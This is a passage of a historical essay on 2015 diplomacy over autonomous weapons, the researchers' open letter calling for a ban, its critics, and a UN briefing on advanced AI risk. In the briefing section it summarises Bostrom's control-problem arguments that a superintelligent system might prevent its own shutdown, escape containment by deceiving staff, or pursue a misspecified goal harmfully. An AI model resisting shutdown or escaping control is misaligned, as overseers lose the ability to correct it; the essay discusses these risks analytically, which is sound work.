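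Still, China probably did mention the two scientists, since a reference to them by name would be an odd thing to imagine and he had no obvious reason to invent it. How much weight China gave to their warnings is unknown. The statement cannot have been a response to Russell's presentation, because the opening debate took place on Monday morning and Russell spoke that afternoon, so the Chinese delegation must have known of his views already. The nearest Chinese text in print dates from November 2015. In the passage that the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law* (2016) reproduces, China called the issue "very complicated", asked states to refrain from "hasty decisions", and did not mention either scientist.

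### Who welcomed the talk, and what states proposed next

Russell recalled that after his presentation he was "extremely popular" with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, and unpopular with the Americans and British. He suspected that the latter two countries wanted to keep their military superiority over any enemy that might develop AI weapons.

His recollection is weak evidence that he persuaded anyone. Cuba and Pakistan had called for a ban in 2014 and again on Monday morning before he spoke, so they were welcoming an ally. Neither Wareham nor UNODA lists any statement by Venezuela that week, so its ambassador presumably approved in private. No delegation is on record as changing its position because of the talk. On Thursday the World Council of Churches reminded the meeting of his remark that AI researchers had come to see that the ethics of their work mattered, but the council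 already sympathised with the campaign.

By Friday the discussion had moved to procedure. Germany and Sweden wanted states to share information about their policies and weapons reviews. Russia, India, China and Belarus thought it was too early for this, before states had agreed on what the weapons were. India added that discussing only transparency could legitimise the weapons. The United States proposed a document on how to conduct weapons reviews, as an interim step that states could agree on in November. The United Kingdom was "not convinced" that new guidelines would be useful.

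These proposals did not address the danger Russell had described. A weapon could pass every national review even if its mass production would make all countries less safe. Information-sharing might slow an arms race by reducing suspicion, but it would not limit how many weapons anyone built.

Wareham counts at least a dozen states in favour of a Group of Governmental Experts, the more formal format. She identifies ten in her summaries of the speeches, including Austria, Germany, the Netherlands and Pakistan. Cuba asked for formal discussions without naming the format. France and India preferred to renew the existing mandate, the United Kingdom supported another informal meeting, and the United States said it was flexible. According to Wareham, India's delegate also said that the outside speakers had been enriching but that the meeting might no longer need them, because the main task was now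 to find common ground among the delegations.

Biontino presented his draft report on Friday afternoon, and the states commented on it. In the draft, as Morley quotes it, he recorded "a general understanding that the debate needs further deepening" and support for continuing in the CCW, with some delegations adding that other forums could complement it. Wareham was less reserved, judging that human control had emerged as a point of convergence and set "a clear direction" for the talks. The members would decide at their annual meeting in November whether to continue, and in what format.

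## July to November 2015: the researchers' open letter and how states responded

In April, Stuart Russell told diplomats in Geneva that AI researchers were still forming a position on autonomous weapons. In May, he addressed the researchers themselves in a comment in *Nature*. It was one of four pieces in *Robotics* (2015), where leading researchers wrote about the risks that intelligent machines pose to society and how to reduce them. In his piece, Russell repeated what he had said in Geneva about the physical limits on the weapons.

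Russell recalled in 2022 that after Geneva, supporters of a treaty in the AI community knew they "would need more than PowerPoint presentations" to win. He came to believe that in arms control the merits of an argument matter less than the interests of the governments hearing it. Unlike a talk, a petition could show those governments how many of the people whose skills they would need did not want to do the work.

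### The letter and what it asked for

The open letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015), a National Public Radio report. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, helped draft it (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, *Media Briefing*, 2015). The Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark had co-founded, hosted the text and verified the signatures. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported that Russell and Walsh announced it at a press conference in Buenos Aires during the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The institute dates the launch to 28 July, but the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists newspaper stories from the day before.

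The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the letter in *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) and told its supporters that the next date to watch was 13 November, when CCW members would decide whether to continue their talks. The campaign did not organise the letter, and the letter did not lead to the UN talks, which were already in their second year. The New Statesman (2017) later reported otherwise on both points.

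The Future of Life Institute's four-paragraph *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons as ones that "select and engage targets without human intervention". Its example is an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because people choose those targets. The signatories thought armies could deploy autonomous weapons within "years, not decades", practically if not legally.

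The signatories spent one sentence on the humanitarian arguments, writing that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce the owner's casualties but might make going to war easier. They did not try to settle this. They wrote that the "key question for humanity today" was whether to start an arms race in AI weapons or prevent one, and that a race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead. Because autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, do not need expensive or scarce materials, they argued, all the significant military powers could mass-produce them until they became "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The weapons would then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords, who could use them for assassinations or to kill members of one ethnic group.

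This was a shorter version, for general readers, of the argument Russell had made in Geneva about the end point. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition* described the letter as an echo of what the campaign had argued since 2013. That is only partly true, because the campaign relied heavily on arguments about protecting civilians and humanitarian law, which the signatories barely mentioned.

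The signatories wrote that most AI researchers, like most chemists and biologists, have no interest in building weapons, and that researchers who did build them might provoke a public backlash against the whole field. Russell made the same argument to GBH. It was partly an appeal to self-interest, and it may have won over colleagues who had never thought much about arms control.

The letter ends by asking for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Both qualifications in that phrase caused trouble. The campaign wanted to ban all autonomous weapons, offensive or defensive. A researcher who had not signed the letter pointed out the difference in The Conversation's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*. In August, Walsh confirmed in The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly* that the word "offensive"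 was deliberate, so the proposed ban would still allow guns such as the Phalanx.

The Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry gun in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, is harder to classify. In one mode a human approves each shot, and in the other the gun fires by itself. Walsh used it to show that a robot could already kill without human intervention. Russell made the same point to GBH about the zone's sentry robots, which he said could track a person two miles away. But a gun that guards a border is defensive on most readings, so the ban might not have covered Walsh and Russell's best example. The delegations in Geneva had also discussed "meaningful human control" for much of April without agreeing on what it meant.

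The letter cites earlier arms treaties as precedents, but it does not mention the United Nations, explicitly ask for a new treaty or propose a way to check that states comply. However, The Conversation's *Open letter we must stop killer robots before they are built* and Communications of the ACM (2015), a computing magazine, both reported that the letter urged the UN to support a ban. Walsh told the magazine that he hoped it would "help move the UN talks along". GBH reported that Russell said a treaty was in the works at the UN, which was premature because the meetings of experts had no authority to negotiate one.

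### Who signed

The signatories included 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics associations, as well as Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and 21 of his staff. The press focused mostly on signatories from outside the field or on its edge, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the linguist Noam Chomsky.

Published counts of the signatures differ mainly because the institute left the list open.

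| Date of count | AI and robotics researchers | Other signatories | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2015 | more than 1,000 | not given | GBH |
| 29 July 2015 | over 1,700 | over 11,000 | Tegmark |
| August 2015 | more than 2,700 | not given | The Conversation |
| 20 October 2015 | about 2,800 | not given | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| 15 January 2016 | 3,037 | more than 17,000 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
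| 2022 | 4,667 | nearly 27,000 | Russell |
| May 2026 | 34,378 in total | | Future of Life Institute |

Some later accounts of the launch give a signature count from a later date. An AI researcher wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016), for example, that over 3,000 colleagues had signed in July, about three times the number at release.

The list of signatories is good evidence that many leading people in AI disliked the idea of these weapons and expected them soon. It is weaker evidence of whether governments would obey a ban, because roboticists have no special knowledge of that subject. No one counted the researchers who saw the letter and chose not to sign.

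The letter attracted a great deal of publicity. The *Financial Times* supported a ban in an editorial. More than a year later, Sauer (2016) wrote in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* that media attention had been widespread, particularly since the letter. Much of the coverage was not what the letter's authors wanted. In *Robot Weapons*, a critical essay for the *New York Times*, Kaplan (2015) noted how often editors illustrated the story with stills from the *Terminator* films.

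### The critics and the replies

The first objections to the letter came within days. In an article that Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes at length, the technology journalist Evan Ackerman argued that nobody could stop armed robots from being developed, and that the useful task was to make them ethical. He compared them with self-driving cars. If a car is 5% more likely to keep its passengers safe than they would be driving themselves, he said, they should let it drive, even though it will sometimes crash. He also said a robot's sensors could determine whether a person has a weapon, whether it is pointing at the robot and whether it has been fired. Ackerman asked whether people were not obliged to develop armed robots if the robots could reduce casualties.

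The letter's argument would hold even if robots never hit the wrong person. Its signatories did not assume that robots would cause more unintended deaths than soldiers do, though Ackerman thought this was their most important assumption. His list of checks covers only the simplest situation, in which someone is threatening the robot, and does not help with deciding whether an attack would do too much harm to civilians nearby. Gizmodo's writer, who had signed the letter, replied that Ackerman had considered only machines that people still controlled in practice, whereas the proposed ban applied to weapons beyond meaningful human control.

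Ronald Arkin, who had debated Noel Sharkey at the 2014 meeting, made the humanitarian case more carefully. In August he wrote in *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, published in IEEE Spectrum, that a ban was premature. He expanded on this in December in *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, published in Communications of the ACM. He gave the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. One cause, he wrote, was "scenario fulfillment", a psychological error that a robot could avoid. He also argued that robots working beside soldiers could report violations of the law, and that soldiers who knew this might behave better.

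Arkin restricted his proposal much more than his critics usually acknowledged. He wanted the weapons used only for narrow missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter, and only in intense wars between states, where fewer civilians would be present than in a counterinsurgency. They would work alongside soldiers, and people could override them while they were running. He again preferred a moratorium to a ban. Since he said the overrides would preserve meaningful human control, the ban the letter called for might not have covered some of the weapons he proposed.

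Arkin's restrictions would work only if everyone with the weapons observed them, and the letter's signatories worried about buyers who would not. Arkin told researchers that if their work was any good, "someone somewhere someday will put it to work in a military system". He meant that scientists could not avoid involvement in military work by refusing military money, but his remark also supports the letter's prediction that the technology would spread.

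Jai Galliott, a robotics researcher who had once supported the campaign, argued against the ban itself. In *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, Galliott (2015) called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless". Walsh, replying in The Conversation, listed four claims from the article: that no robot can really kill without human intervention, that armies already have such weapons, that sentient robots are the real worry, and that UN bans are virtually useless. He answered the first by citing the Korean sentry gun. On the second, he pointed out that landmines had existed before the treaty against them, and that states had since destroyed 46 million. He said the third was beside the point, because the letter did not discuss sentience and "even stupid AI" could be dangerous in a weapon.

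Walsh answered the fourth claim by arguing that bans had succeeded against biological weapons, nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers. Where states had broken a ban or stayed outside it, as with chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, he argued that stigma had still limited use. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that bans are useless, but it does not show that this particular ban would work. Mims (2015) argued in the *Wall Street Journal* article *We're Fighting Killer Robots the Wrong Way* that stopping government-sponsored research would not be enough, because the weapons did not depend on military contracts. If, as the letter reasoned, the weapons need no scarce materials, inspectors have no equivalent of enriched uranium to look for. A ban could still keep large manufacturers from mass-producing them, which would matter a good deal if scale is the main danger, but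 it would be harder to keep a small group from assembling a few.

In the same reply, Walsh overstated the support for a ban. He listed the ICRC, the ambassadors of Germany and Japan and, "for the time being", the US Department of Defense as backing one. US policy required appropriate human judgement, which is different from a ban, and the ICRC was asking states to set limits on autonomy. The campaign's own list of governments favouring a ban, from that October, does not include Germany, Japan or the United States.

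Moshe Vardi, the editor of *Communications of the ACM*, doubted both sides. He argued in *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that the concept of autonomy was "intrinsically vague". In the first *Terminator* film, a computer network picks the victim and the robot only carries out the order, so by the letter's definition the robot might not be autonomous. Real attacks also result from many decisions by people and machines, and it may be impossible to say which one was the decision to kill. Russell had told delegates in April that defining autonomy was straightforward, which is easier to maintain for a single quadcopter than for a network. Vardi was equally sceptical of Arkin, because Vardi expected military designers to care mainly about making weapons more lethal.

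Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer, called the proposal "unrealistic and dangerous". On 12 October, Tegmark (2015) announced in *Wallace defends AI weapons* that he had written a response with Russell and Walsh. By then the First Committee was meeting in New York.

### The First Committee, October 2015

No state proposed a resolution on autonomous weapons for the First Committee to vote on. Christof Heyns warned in The Guardian's *UN delay could open door to robot wars, say experts* (2015) that the Geneva process might "get stuck" while developers invested money and would want a return on it. On 16 October Mary Wareham told the committee, in a statement for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), that the CCW was "aiming too low and going too slow". She mentioned AI experts among the supporters of a ban and asked for a formal Group of Governmental Experts.

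Walsh came to New York at the campaign's invitation. On 20 October he spoke to reporters in the morning at a church centre across the street from the UN, and to delegates inside the building at lunchtime. According to the programme in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Addressing Concerns Over Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), Costa Rica's ambassador introduced the lunchtime session, and Walsh spoke alongside Wareham, the Canadian law professor Ian Kerr and Richard Moyes of Article 36. Moyes was also connected to the letter, because the Future of Life Institute was funding his group's research on meaningful human control. Walsh's university, UNSW (2015), announced that he would "address the United Nations", although the session was a 75-minute side event.

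He tried to move the discussion away from science fiction. AzVision's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warns UN of threat* (2015), a reprint of a Guardian report, quotes him as saying that the Terminator was "perhaps 50 or so years away". He was concerned about much simpler technology, and told an Australian newspaper that it would take very little for a computer to replace the soldiers who still controlled Predator drones remotely. By contrast, at another briefing at UN headquarters that month, Tegmark and Nick Bostrom discussed the risks of far more advanced AI. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, had also held a side event on autonomous weapons on 9 October.

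By the end of the month at least 32 states and five groups of states had raised autonomous weapons in the committee, compared with 23 states in 2014 and 16 in 2013. *Concern & support at First Committee* (2015), by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, collects extracts from their statements. Botswana, Kuwait, Lebanon and Romania gave their views for the first time. Few speakers mentioned artificial intelligence by name. Switzerland did so in passing, and Algeria saw promise in it but worried about terrorists. Kuwait wanted the technology monitored, and Egypt, speaking for the Arab Group, called for restrictions on its use in autonomous weapons.

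None of the extracts cites the open letter. A reference could be missing, since the extracts are incomplete and some are only notes. But the campaign was promoting the letter and had good reason to include any mention of it.

Pakistan came closest to quoting the letter. On 26 October it repeated its usual case for a ban. On 30 October its delegate added that autonomous weapons were "rightly being described as the next revolution in military affairs", comparable to gunpowder and nuclear weapons, that weapons based on AI "may not require costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials", and that an arms race would be inevitable. The letter contains the same comparison, prediction and unusual phrase about raw materials, so it is hard to doubt that Pakistan borrowed them. Pakistan's wording is slightly closer to the campaign's summary of the letter, which also has "may not require" where the signatories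 wrote "require no". A Pakistani diplomat had probably read one or the other. The letter gave Pakistan new reasons for a ban it already supported, and Pakistan went further than the signatories by asking for rules on the development and use of AI.

Other governments raised similar worries, but their statements show no sign of the letter. China spoke on 9 October of an "emerging arms race in the hi-tech field" and of risks to the survival of mankind. India wanted states to consider how the spread of these weapons would affect international security, a concern it had already raised in Geneva. Ireland acknowledged the "many side events and briefings" during the session and treated them as a reason to strengthen the CCW's mandate.

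### The new mandate, November 2015

The CCW's members met in Geneva on 12 and 13 November under Ambassador Ravinatha Aryasinha of Sri Lanka. Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015) lists eleven delegations that wanted more formal talks, for instance in a Group of Governmental Experts: Austria, China, Croatia, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Switzerland. New Zealand and South Korea asked for a stronger mandate without specifying a format.

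Russia resisted most openly, saying that a formal process was premature because the technology was still "virtual", with no working models. This was nearly the opposite of the view in the open letter that 2,800 researchers had signed, but nobody is on record as citing the letter in reply. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2015) lists 23 states that spoke in the session on autonomous weapons, but no individual AI researcher.

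The United States was willing to continue talking but thought it too early to decide where the talks should lead. It objected that "meaningful human control" was too narrow and amounted to a ban. The United Kingdom still considered existing law sufficient. Israel opposed a ban and wanted to proceed step by step. The British also asked to exclude non-governmental organisations from an informal consultation. Mexico objected from the floor, no state supported the British request, and the meeting recognised that it set no precedent.

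China's position is unclear. Reaching Critical Will counts it among the states that called for a ban at this meeting, with Cuba, Pakistan, Zambia and Zimbabwe. But in its published text from that month, China warned against "hasty decisions", and Walsh had named it in October as one of the countries resisting a ban. China may have wanted formal talks and a prohibition in principle without being in a hurry to define what it would prohibit.

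The members agreed to hold a third informal meeting of experts from 11 to 15 April 2016, again for up to five days and again chaired by Michael Biontino of Germany. The new mandate, published by the Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka (2015), was mostly the same as the old one, which UNODA reproduces. The experts would "discuss further the questions", where before they were to "discuss the questions". The chair, who previously had to submit a report "objectively reflecting the discussions held", would now report in a personal capacity to the Review Conference in December 2016. The new mandate also added one sentence, under which the meeting "may agree by consensus on recommendations for further work" for the Review Conference to consider.

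Aryasinha called this "an important step forward" because states would now have to say what should happen next. That slightly overstated the mandate, which allowed recommendations but did not require any. The recommendations could concern only further work, so the experts could propose another round of talks but not a rule about weapons. Any recommendation also needed consensus, so Russia or any other member could block it in April. The campaign saw the mandate as an improvement but complained that it "lacks ambition" and showed no urgency.

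## October 2015: a briefing on the risks of advanced AI at UN headquarters

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom spoke at UN headquarters in New York on 7 October 2015, about two weeks before Toby Walsh's lunchtime session there on autonomous weapons. They were concerned that people might lose control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. Georgia's mission to the UN organised the meeting, a side event, with the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI). UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015) reports 130 participants from more than 65 countries.

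The meeting took place on 7 October, according to UNICRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Gizmodo dated it to 14 October, probably because Tegmark (2015) posted a link to the recording that day in *AI safety at the United Nations*. The later date is impossible, since Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015) appeared on 12 October and placed the event in the previous week.

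### Why AI was on the programme

The main topic was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, which include terrorist attacks, industrial accidents and natural outbreaks of disease. A CBRN national action plan sets a country's priorities for preventing and handling such events. Georgia was the first country to adopt a plan with UNICRI's support, and it wanted other countries to do the same. The Ministry of Internal Affairs of Georgia dates the plan's approval to March 2015, but Georgian officials had been presenting it abroad since the previous year. UNICRI's *High-level Side Event at the Sixty-ninth Session* describes a side event they held at the General Assembly in 2014. The 2015 event had nearly the same title, with artificial intelligence added.

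UNICRI had its own reason to include AI. The institute had begun a programme on the security implications of AI and robotics, in early 2015 by most of its accounts, and wanted governments to take notice. It argued that these technologies could change the nature of security threats, and that officials had to understand them before they could prevent misuse. It connected them to CBRN because a terrorist group that has obtained a toxic or radioactive material still has to get it to a target, and UNICRI thought autonomous systems would appeal to such groups as "delivery mechanisms".

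Irakli Beridze, the UNICRI adviser who later headed its AI centre, gave two examples of this danger in a 2016 set of slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the United Nations*. In the first, a drone carrying radioactive material landed on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office in April 2015. In the second, French authorities reported drones flying over nuclear facilities at night between October 2014 and February 2015, and a British nuclear expert then warned that terrorists could use drones against Britain's nuclear sites.

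These incidents show that cheap aircraft could get past the guards at sensitive buildings. They are much weaker evidence about the risks of AI, because a person with a remote control could have carried out either one. Autonomy might let one attacker launch many drones, or fly them where a radio signal would not reach, but neither incident was an example of this.

Cindy Smith, UNICRI's director, told the meeting that countries had a shared responsibility to "prevent the deliberate misuse of new breakthroughs". No country could protect itself alone, she said, so governments had to look beyond their borders to keep their citizens safe. She recommended sharing knowledge and developing a common view of security. UNICRI took the same approach to CBRN risks in an EU-funded initiative involving more than 50 countries.

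### What Tegmark and Bostrom said

The AI briefing came late in the meeting, and UNICRI marks its start at almost an hour and fifty minutes into the recording. Tegmark began about five minutes later and Bostrom about twenty minutes after him. The count of 130 participants is for the whole event, and some may have left before the briefing began.

Published accounts cover Bostrom's talk much more fully than Tegmark's. Tegmark wrote that the UN had invited the two of them to speak "about how to avoid AI risk", and that he had never been there before. Gizmodo reported that both men thought AI could change society in profoundly positive ways and asked how it might quickly get out of control.

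Tegmark explained why he thought the subject urgent in other writing from the period. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), a collection of short essays, he compared AI with fire, which people learned to make before they developed fire extinguishers and safety codes. He argued that it is natural to begin by making a technology work, but that once success is in sight, researchers should also study how to avoid the pitfalls. He thought this mattered more for more powerful technologies, such as nuclear energy, synthetic biology and AI. *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (Tegmark, 2016), which appeared three months after the UN event, describes a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it.

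The comparison with fire supports the case for safety research, but it also shows how AI might differ. People learned fire safety by trial and error, rebuilding after fires that destroyed houses and sometimes cities, but this method would not work for an AI accident that nobody survived.

Bostrom began with this type of accident. He told the delegates about existential risks, which he defined as risks that could prematurely end intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically destroy its potential. He said that all the really big ones came from human activity. People had survived earthquakes, plagues and asteroid strikes, but in this century they would introduce "entirely new phenomena and factors into the world", mostly through technologies that did not exist yet.

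The reasoning depends on humanity's track record. If natural disasters were likely to wipe out humanity in any given century, people would probably not have survived for thousands of centuries, so the natural risk must be fairly low. Humanity has no such record with a technology that nobody has built. The lack of a record does not show that the new risks are high, so Bostrom needed a further argument about AI.

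Bostrom described what he called the control problem, which is how to make sure that a superintelligent system, one whose abilities greatly exceed those of humans, does what people want. He told the meeting that there were "plausible scenarios in which superintelligent systems become very powerful". He called the problem unsolved and said that people who hear about it tend to think of a solution at once, but that these solutions fail on closer examination.

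The accounts of the UN talk do not list the solutions Bostrom had in mind, but he had discussed several in a TED talk publicised that year by CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk. One is to switch the machine off, but he said a system cleverer than people could anticipate and prevent this. Another is to keep it in a sealed computer with no outside connection, but human hackers regularly get into secure systems by deceiving staff, and a superintelligent system might get out the same way. A third is to give it a harmless goal. Bostrom's example was a machine with the goal of making people smile, which might find that the most effective method was to put electrodes in their faces. He concluded that nobody should count on containing such a system for ever, and that it was safer to build one that shared human values, so that it would do no harm if it escaped.

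His case therefore requires that a system pursue a goal very capably and that its makers fail to specify the goal correctly. The machine need not be malicious or conscious. In 2015, the first condition was the weakest part of the case, because nobody had built anything close to such a system. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom published the month after the UN event, reported that many prominent AI researchers found his basic views implausible, or thought that they distracted from nearer benefits and moral dilemmas. It also pointed out that AI at the time could barely guide a robot to open a door.

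One of the critics was Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle and had called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". The Future of Life Institute nevertheless lists him as a signatory of its July letter on autonomous weapons. He evidently thought armed robots were a real danger, though he considered the threat from superintelligence fanciful. Diplomats who had heard in Geneva that AI researchers were worried about weapons could not assume those researchers agreed with Bostrom.

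### When it might happen, and what to do

No published account records either speaker giving the delegates a date. The remark in Gizmodo's report that superintelligence might be decades away was the writer's own. Bostrom did have figures, which he had shown to AI researchers at a conference in Puerto Rico that January. In *The Road Ahead*, he combined surveys of four groups of specialists on when machines would reach human-level intelligence. The combined estimates gave a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The groups' estimates differed somewhat, and the group labelled "TOP100" put the 50% point at 2050.

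The first and last dates were more than fifty years apart, which made the figures hard to plan with. Bostrom was at least as concerned about what would happen after machines reached the human level. His slides described three speeds at which AI could rise to superintelligence: slow, over decades or centuries; intermediate, over months or years; and fast, over minutes, hours or days. In his TED talk he argued that the gap between a dull person and a brilliant one, which seems vast to people, may be small for an improving machine. If so, AI could pass through the human range quickly, and governments would have little time to react.

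This is why Bostrom said at the UN that people would need the control mechanisms before they built the systems. Governments can normally wait for a technology to cause some harm before they regulate it, as they did with cars and aircraft, but Bostrom thought that waiting for the first serious failure of a superintelligent system could be too late. His advice did not depend on when such systems would arrive, although it would be less urgent if they were a long way off.

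Bostrom closed by calling for a field of research on the foundations and engineering of the control problem, one that would attract the best people in mathematics and computer science. He also asked for close collaboration between AI safety researchers and AI developers, and for all long-range AI projects to adopt what he called the Common Good Principle. In the version he had shown in Puerto Rico, anyone who built a superintelligence had to do so for everyone's benefit and in keeping with "widely shared ethical ideals". He had added that companies could still earn money from their work along the way.

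Nothing in the accounts suggests that he asked the delegates for a treaty, a resolution or a regulation. His recommendations closely resembled the list he had given the researchers in January, and most were for researchers and companies to carry out. A government could have funded the research and endorsed the principle, but even a fully persuaded diplomat would have had no text to propose to other states. The campaign against autonomous weapons, by contrast, told delegates exactly what it wanted them to do at their next meeting.

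A fair reason for this was that nobody knew how to control a superintelligent system, so a treaty could hardly have required developers to use a method that did not exist. States could have discussed other measures, such as reporting on large AI projects or agreeing to consult one another if progress sped up. The published accounts do not record either speaker suggesting such measures.

The accounts from UNICRI, the speakers' institutes, Oxford and Gizmodo describe what the organisers and experts said, but include no questions from delegates or replies from governments. The attendance figure is evidence that many countries sent someone to a meeting on CBRN plans and AI, but it does not show what any of them thought of the warning.

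### Misuse and loss of control

In its review of the year, the Future of Life Institute called the meeting "a United Nations event about AI safety". That was true of the two scientists' talks, but the hosts were mainly worried about people who would use AI to do harm. Bostrom's concern was AI that might do harm even though its owners wanted it to be safe.

In an article the year before, Tegmark, Stuart Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek had written that the short-term impact of AI "depends on who controls it", while the long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". Gizmodo quoted the article in its report of the meeting. Smith's remark about deliberate misuse concerned the short-term question of who controls AI. Her solution was for governments to cooperate in keeping dangerous tools away from criminals and terrorists. This would do little against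 the long-term danger, because even a responsible laboratory could build a system it was unable to control.

National action plans suited the hosts' problem fairly well. A government can license laboratories, guard radioactive sources, train its police and decide which ministry takes charge in an emergency. A plan for superintelligence would have had few known measures to list. The danger would come from software and the knowledge of how to write it, which customs officers cannot detect the way they detect radioactive material.

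The hosts and speakers were both concerned with rare events that could cross borders and have very large consequences. CBRN planning covers accidents as well as attacks, so a loss of control over AI was not entirely foreign to the field. Bostrom's wider point about future technologies also applied to engineered diseases, which the hosts' field already covered. UNICRI mentioned existential risk again in the following months, though never as its main subject.

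### From the briefing to a centre in The Hague

UNICRI next briefed members of the chemical weapons treaty on the subject on 30 November 2015, during their annual conference in The Hague. It held the side event with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, and the Hague Security Delta, a Dutch network of security companies and institutions. The draft programme (Hague Security Delta, 2015) lists Noel Sharkey and a speaker from Tegmark's or Bostrom's institute, both still to be confirmed.

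Most of the discussion was practical. According to UNICRI's *Emerging Technologies and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2015), the OPCW's deputy director-general, Hamid Ali Rao, said that autonomous machines could detect chemicals in places too dangerous for inspectors. Other speakers warned that criminals and terrorists might exploit security gaps that nobody fully understood yet. UNICRI's account has one sentence on the long term, which says that artificial superintelligence "may even pose societal risks of an existential nature".

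A week later, on 7 December, Georgia's ambassador to the UN, Kaha Imnadze, made a statement in New York as chair of the UN Group of Friends of CBRN Risk Mitigation and Security Governance, which Georgia, Morocco and the Philippines had founded to raise CBRN issues at the UN. Beridze's slides quote part of the statement, about "enhancing international awareness of the current and future capabilities" of AI and autonomous robotics. UNICRI had described the aim of the October briefing in almost the same words, so Imnadze, or whoever drafted his statement, probably took them from the institute.

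This is the clearest sign that the October event affected what a government said at the UN, but it is a small one. Georgia had co-hosted the briefing, so its ambassador was repeating an aim his own mission already shared. The quoted fragment has no main verb, so it is unclear whether the group was promising to raise awareness or thanking UNICRI for doing so. Either way, the group did not propose a rule or a negotiation.

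The Group of Friends and UNICRI held another side event at the General Assembly the next autumn, this time on terrorism. Beridze's slides date it to October 2016, but UNICRI's announcement, *High-level Side Event on CBRN Risk Mitigation* (2016), gives 29 September. UNICRI's *The UN Group of Friends on Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear (CBRN)* (2016) reports that more than 120 delegates attended and that the group had grown to 14 countries.

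The invited experts came from the FBI, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Yale University and two companies. One company was 1QBit, a Canadian firm that makes software for quantum computers. Beridze's slides show that Landon Downs represented it. UNICRI names nobody from Tegmark's or Bostrom's institute. The panel discussed AI together with very small drones, biological security and cybersecurity. In its report, UNICRI repeated its 2015 sentence about terrorists and delivery mechanisms almost word for word and did not mention superintelligence or existential risk.

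At this meeting Smith announced that UNICRI was opening a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in The Hague, the first of its kind in the UN system. Its aim was to improve understanding of the benefits and risks of AI through research, training and meetings, so that officials could discuss them "in an appropriate and balanced manner". The centre took some time to set up:

| Date | Step |
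|---|---|
| 29 September 2016 | Smith announces the centre in New York |
| 7 September 2017 | UNICRI and the Netherlands sign the host country agreement |
| 2 July 2018 | UNICRI announces a partnership with 1QBit |
| 10 July 2019 | UNICRI and its Dutch partners formally launch the centre at the Peace Palace |

UNICRI dates the centre's opening to September 2017. The Dutch foreign ministry and the city of The Hague have supported the centre from the start, as UNICRI (2017) acknowledged when it signed the agreement. The company 1QBit, whose representative had briefed delegates in 2016, promised two years later to help design and carry out the centre's activities (1QBit, 2018). UNICRI (2019) listed the company as a supporter alongside the ministry and the city. The European Union has paid for at least one of the centre's projects.

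UNICRI's AI programme already existed when Tegmark and Bostrom spoke, and their briefing was one of its first activities. This order of events suggests that the two scientists should not be credited with the centre. Beridze gave a similar account to the Global Initiative (2018), a research organisation that studies organised crime. He said that the UN had not been much involved in AI discussions before, and that his institute had begun raising awareness with the 2015 event. Tegmark and Bostrom may have helped the programme by drawing attention to it, but nobody involved has said that they changed its direction.

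UNICRI had some further contact with the AI safety community. In February 2017 it ran a workshop for journalists and security professionals at the University of Cambridge, and it lists Sharkey, Kyle Scott of Bostrom's institute and Natalie Mullin of 1QBit among the speakers. After the centre opened, its work moved towards policing. In July 2018 it held a meeting in Singapore on AI for law enforcement with INTERPOL, the international police organisation.

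In April 2019 UNICRI returned to UN headquarters for an event with INTERPOL and the missions of Georgia, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. UNICRI's *High-Level Event* (2019) records 150 people at the meeting, with speakers from the New York Police Department, NATO, Google and PredPol, a company that sold software for predicting where crimes would happen. They discussed how police could use AI to prevent crime and terrorism, how criminals might misuse it, and how to protect human rights. Georgia had also been a host in 2015, but the subject had since shifted from the risks of advanced AI to everyday police work.

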